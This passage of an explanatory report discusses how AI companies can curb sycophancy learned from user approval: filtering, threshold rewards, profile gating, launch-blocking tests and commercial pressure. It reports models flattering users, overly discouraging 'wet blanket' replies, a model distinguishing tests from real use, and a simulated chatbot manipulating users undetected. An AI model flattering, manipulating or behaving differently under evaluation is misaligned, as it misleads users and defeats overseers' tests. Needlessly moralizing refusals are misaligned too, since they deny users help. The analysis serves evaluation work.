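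In Meta's hearts experiment, Han and colleagues used a small safety classifier to try to filter out the examples that taught the reward model to penalize proper refusals. The bias hardly changed, so they kept the data and relied on a separate safety reward.

Filters can also look better at first than they turn out to be. Yi and colleagues explain that rejecting bad outputs reduces random error right away, but every round also adds a little of the filter's own bias, so the early gains level off and may reverse. A company that uses a language model to filter out flattery should therefore check the filter against human experts periodically, not only when it installs it.

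Giving users' approval less weight is the simplest change during training. In Meta's live test, the model trained with a lower weight on hearts still got more hearts than the baseline, without the repetitive goodbyes that came with the higher weight. The researchers found that trying several weights effectively limited such side effects, but its effect on flattery is unknown.

Han and colleagues suggest a stricter rule that they didn't test. The company would count approval only for replies that are already helpful enough, instead of adding approval to helpfulness. Suppose three replies to Ruth get these invented scores out of 10.

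| Reply | Helpfulness | Approval | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise without a warning | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Kind warning | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Curt warning | 8 | 3 | 11 |

If training rewards the sum of the helpfulness and approval scores, the reply that praises the user wins. If a reply must score at least 7 for helpfulness before approval counts, that reply is excluded and the kind warning wins. Users still influence the tone, but their approval can't make up for a missing fact. The rule fails if the helpfulness scorer also overlooks the missing warning, which is quite possible because the scorer has to notice the assumption in the budget.

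Two further measures address repeated training. One is to include a fixed share of human reference data in every round, which in theory keeps selection from completely determining what the model produces. The other is to keep the preferences of groups with different tastes separate instead of averaging them into a single reward. Community Alignment's overlapping ratings would help with this because they show which disagreements the average hides.

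A company could also measure each new model's drift from one fixed model instead of from its predecessor. In the earlier example of ten gentle training runs, the share of agreeable answers would then stay near 34% instead of reaching 76%. This would also hold back improvements the company wants, so it would have to update the fixed model occasionally and check each updated version for flattery.

### Keeping profiles away from factual questions

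Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that assistants withhold a user's profile, or summarize it differently, when a question calls for correction. At best, this would prevent the increase in agreement of about 7 percentage points that a matching profile caused in their experiment, but it would not reduce the agreement that occurred without a profile.

Nobody seems to have tested such a gate in a working product, and deciding when to close it is difficult. An assistant can answer "What is the capital of France?" without a profile. "Is my budget realistic?" is also partly factual, but a good answer may depend on Ruth's savings, which her profile might contain. Accurate memories helped models answer correctly in Bensal and colleagues' study, so a gate that closes too often would make the assistant worse.

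As a compromise, the assistant could assess the budget without seeing Ruth's hopes, then use her profile to decide how to phrase the result. This would protect the user immediately and keep some profile-driven flattery out of the replies a company saves for training. Earlier messages in the conversation could still push the assistant toward agreement.

### Tests that can stop a release

After the April 2025 episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user tests look good. It also said it might invite volunteers to try some models and give direct feedback before launch. The promise to block launches matters more than the volunteer testing, because in April OpenAI released the model despite warnings from its own testers. But OpenAI didn't specify a flattery score that would block a launch.

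Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but a slight rise in "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Measuring both is good practice, because a company that tests only for flattery can pass the test by making its assistant too negative.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August update of ChatGPT's everyday models, has no section on sycophancy, but it tests emotional reliance and mental health in long conversations with simulated users who try to provoke bad replies. On self-harm, 90.1% of replies from the larger model, Sol, were acceptable, a statistically significant decline from 96.7% for its predecessor. OpenAI released Sol anyway because experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

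Unlike in April 2025, OpenAI counted bad replies in this live experiment rather than likes. These tests use deliberately difficult conversations, so the scores don't describe ordinary use. A test can block a launch only if the company has decided beforehand what to do when a live experiment contradicts it.

A company can also patch a model that does badly on a test. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did, and largely addressed this by changing the instructions that Claude receives on its website. Such a patch works quickly but, like a preset, does not change the model's weights, so the problem can return wherever the instructions are missing.

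Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, though so far this has had only modest effects on its behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, standard sycophancy tests missed a chatbot that manipulated 2% of its users.

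Testing each preset separately, with realistic profiles attached, would catch more of these cases. Companies should also compare each model with a much older one. If a company allows each release to be up to 2 percentage points more sycophantic than the last, ten releases can add 20 points without failing a test.

### Is it paternalistic to overrule users?

Many of these safeguards give less weight to what users say they like. Han and colleagues argue against this because expert annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities may differ from users'. If an adult wants an encouraging assistant, it is fair to ask why a company's idea of a good answer should prevail. OpenAI says that interpreting user feedback correctly is "ultimately our responsibility", which leaves the company a lot of room to apply its own taste.

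The objection is weakest when users would change their minds if they knew more. For example, training on ratings given after users have seen the outcome replaces their first impressions with their own better-informed judgments. Likewise, someone who praises a chatbot for its objectivity hasn't knowingly asked it to take their side.

But later judgments aren't always better. People blame good advice for outcomes caused by bad luck, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues deliberately don't decide which of a user's ratings is correct. Some people also enjoy flattery even when they recognize it. A company can respect that by offering a gushing tone to those who choose it, without letting their ratings change everyone else's assistant.

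The hardest cases are moral and political questions on which informed people disagree. "Correcting" the user on these may mean substituting the company's opinion for theirs, so representative raters or a fair account of both sides seem preferable to an expert's verdict. Ruth's first-week figure isn't such a case. She can decide how gently she wants to be warned about it and whether to open the shop anyway, but she needs the warning to decide.

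### The commercial pressure

Even companies that accept all of this have a reason to keep what users like. In Meta's data, a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of first-day replies that got a heart was associated with 8% higher odds that the user would still be active in the second week. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. These are correlations, so making a model more likable may not improve retention as much.

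Han and colleagues propose screening new models by predicted hearts, which would block any release that users would like less. A franker model could therefore pass the sycophancy test but fail this one, and the company would have to choose which test to follow.

It is unclear how much frankness puts users off. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with condemnation in their live chats, so their results don't show how people would react to a tactful correction. The more honest shopping assistant scored only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale, a difference well within chance. Neither study followed people long enough to see whether they came back. A company could find out by giving a small random group of users the franker model for six months and comparing how many of them stay with how many other users do.
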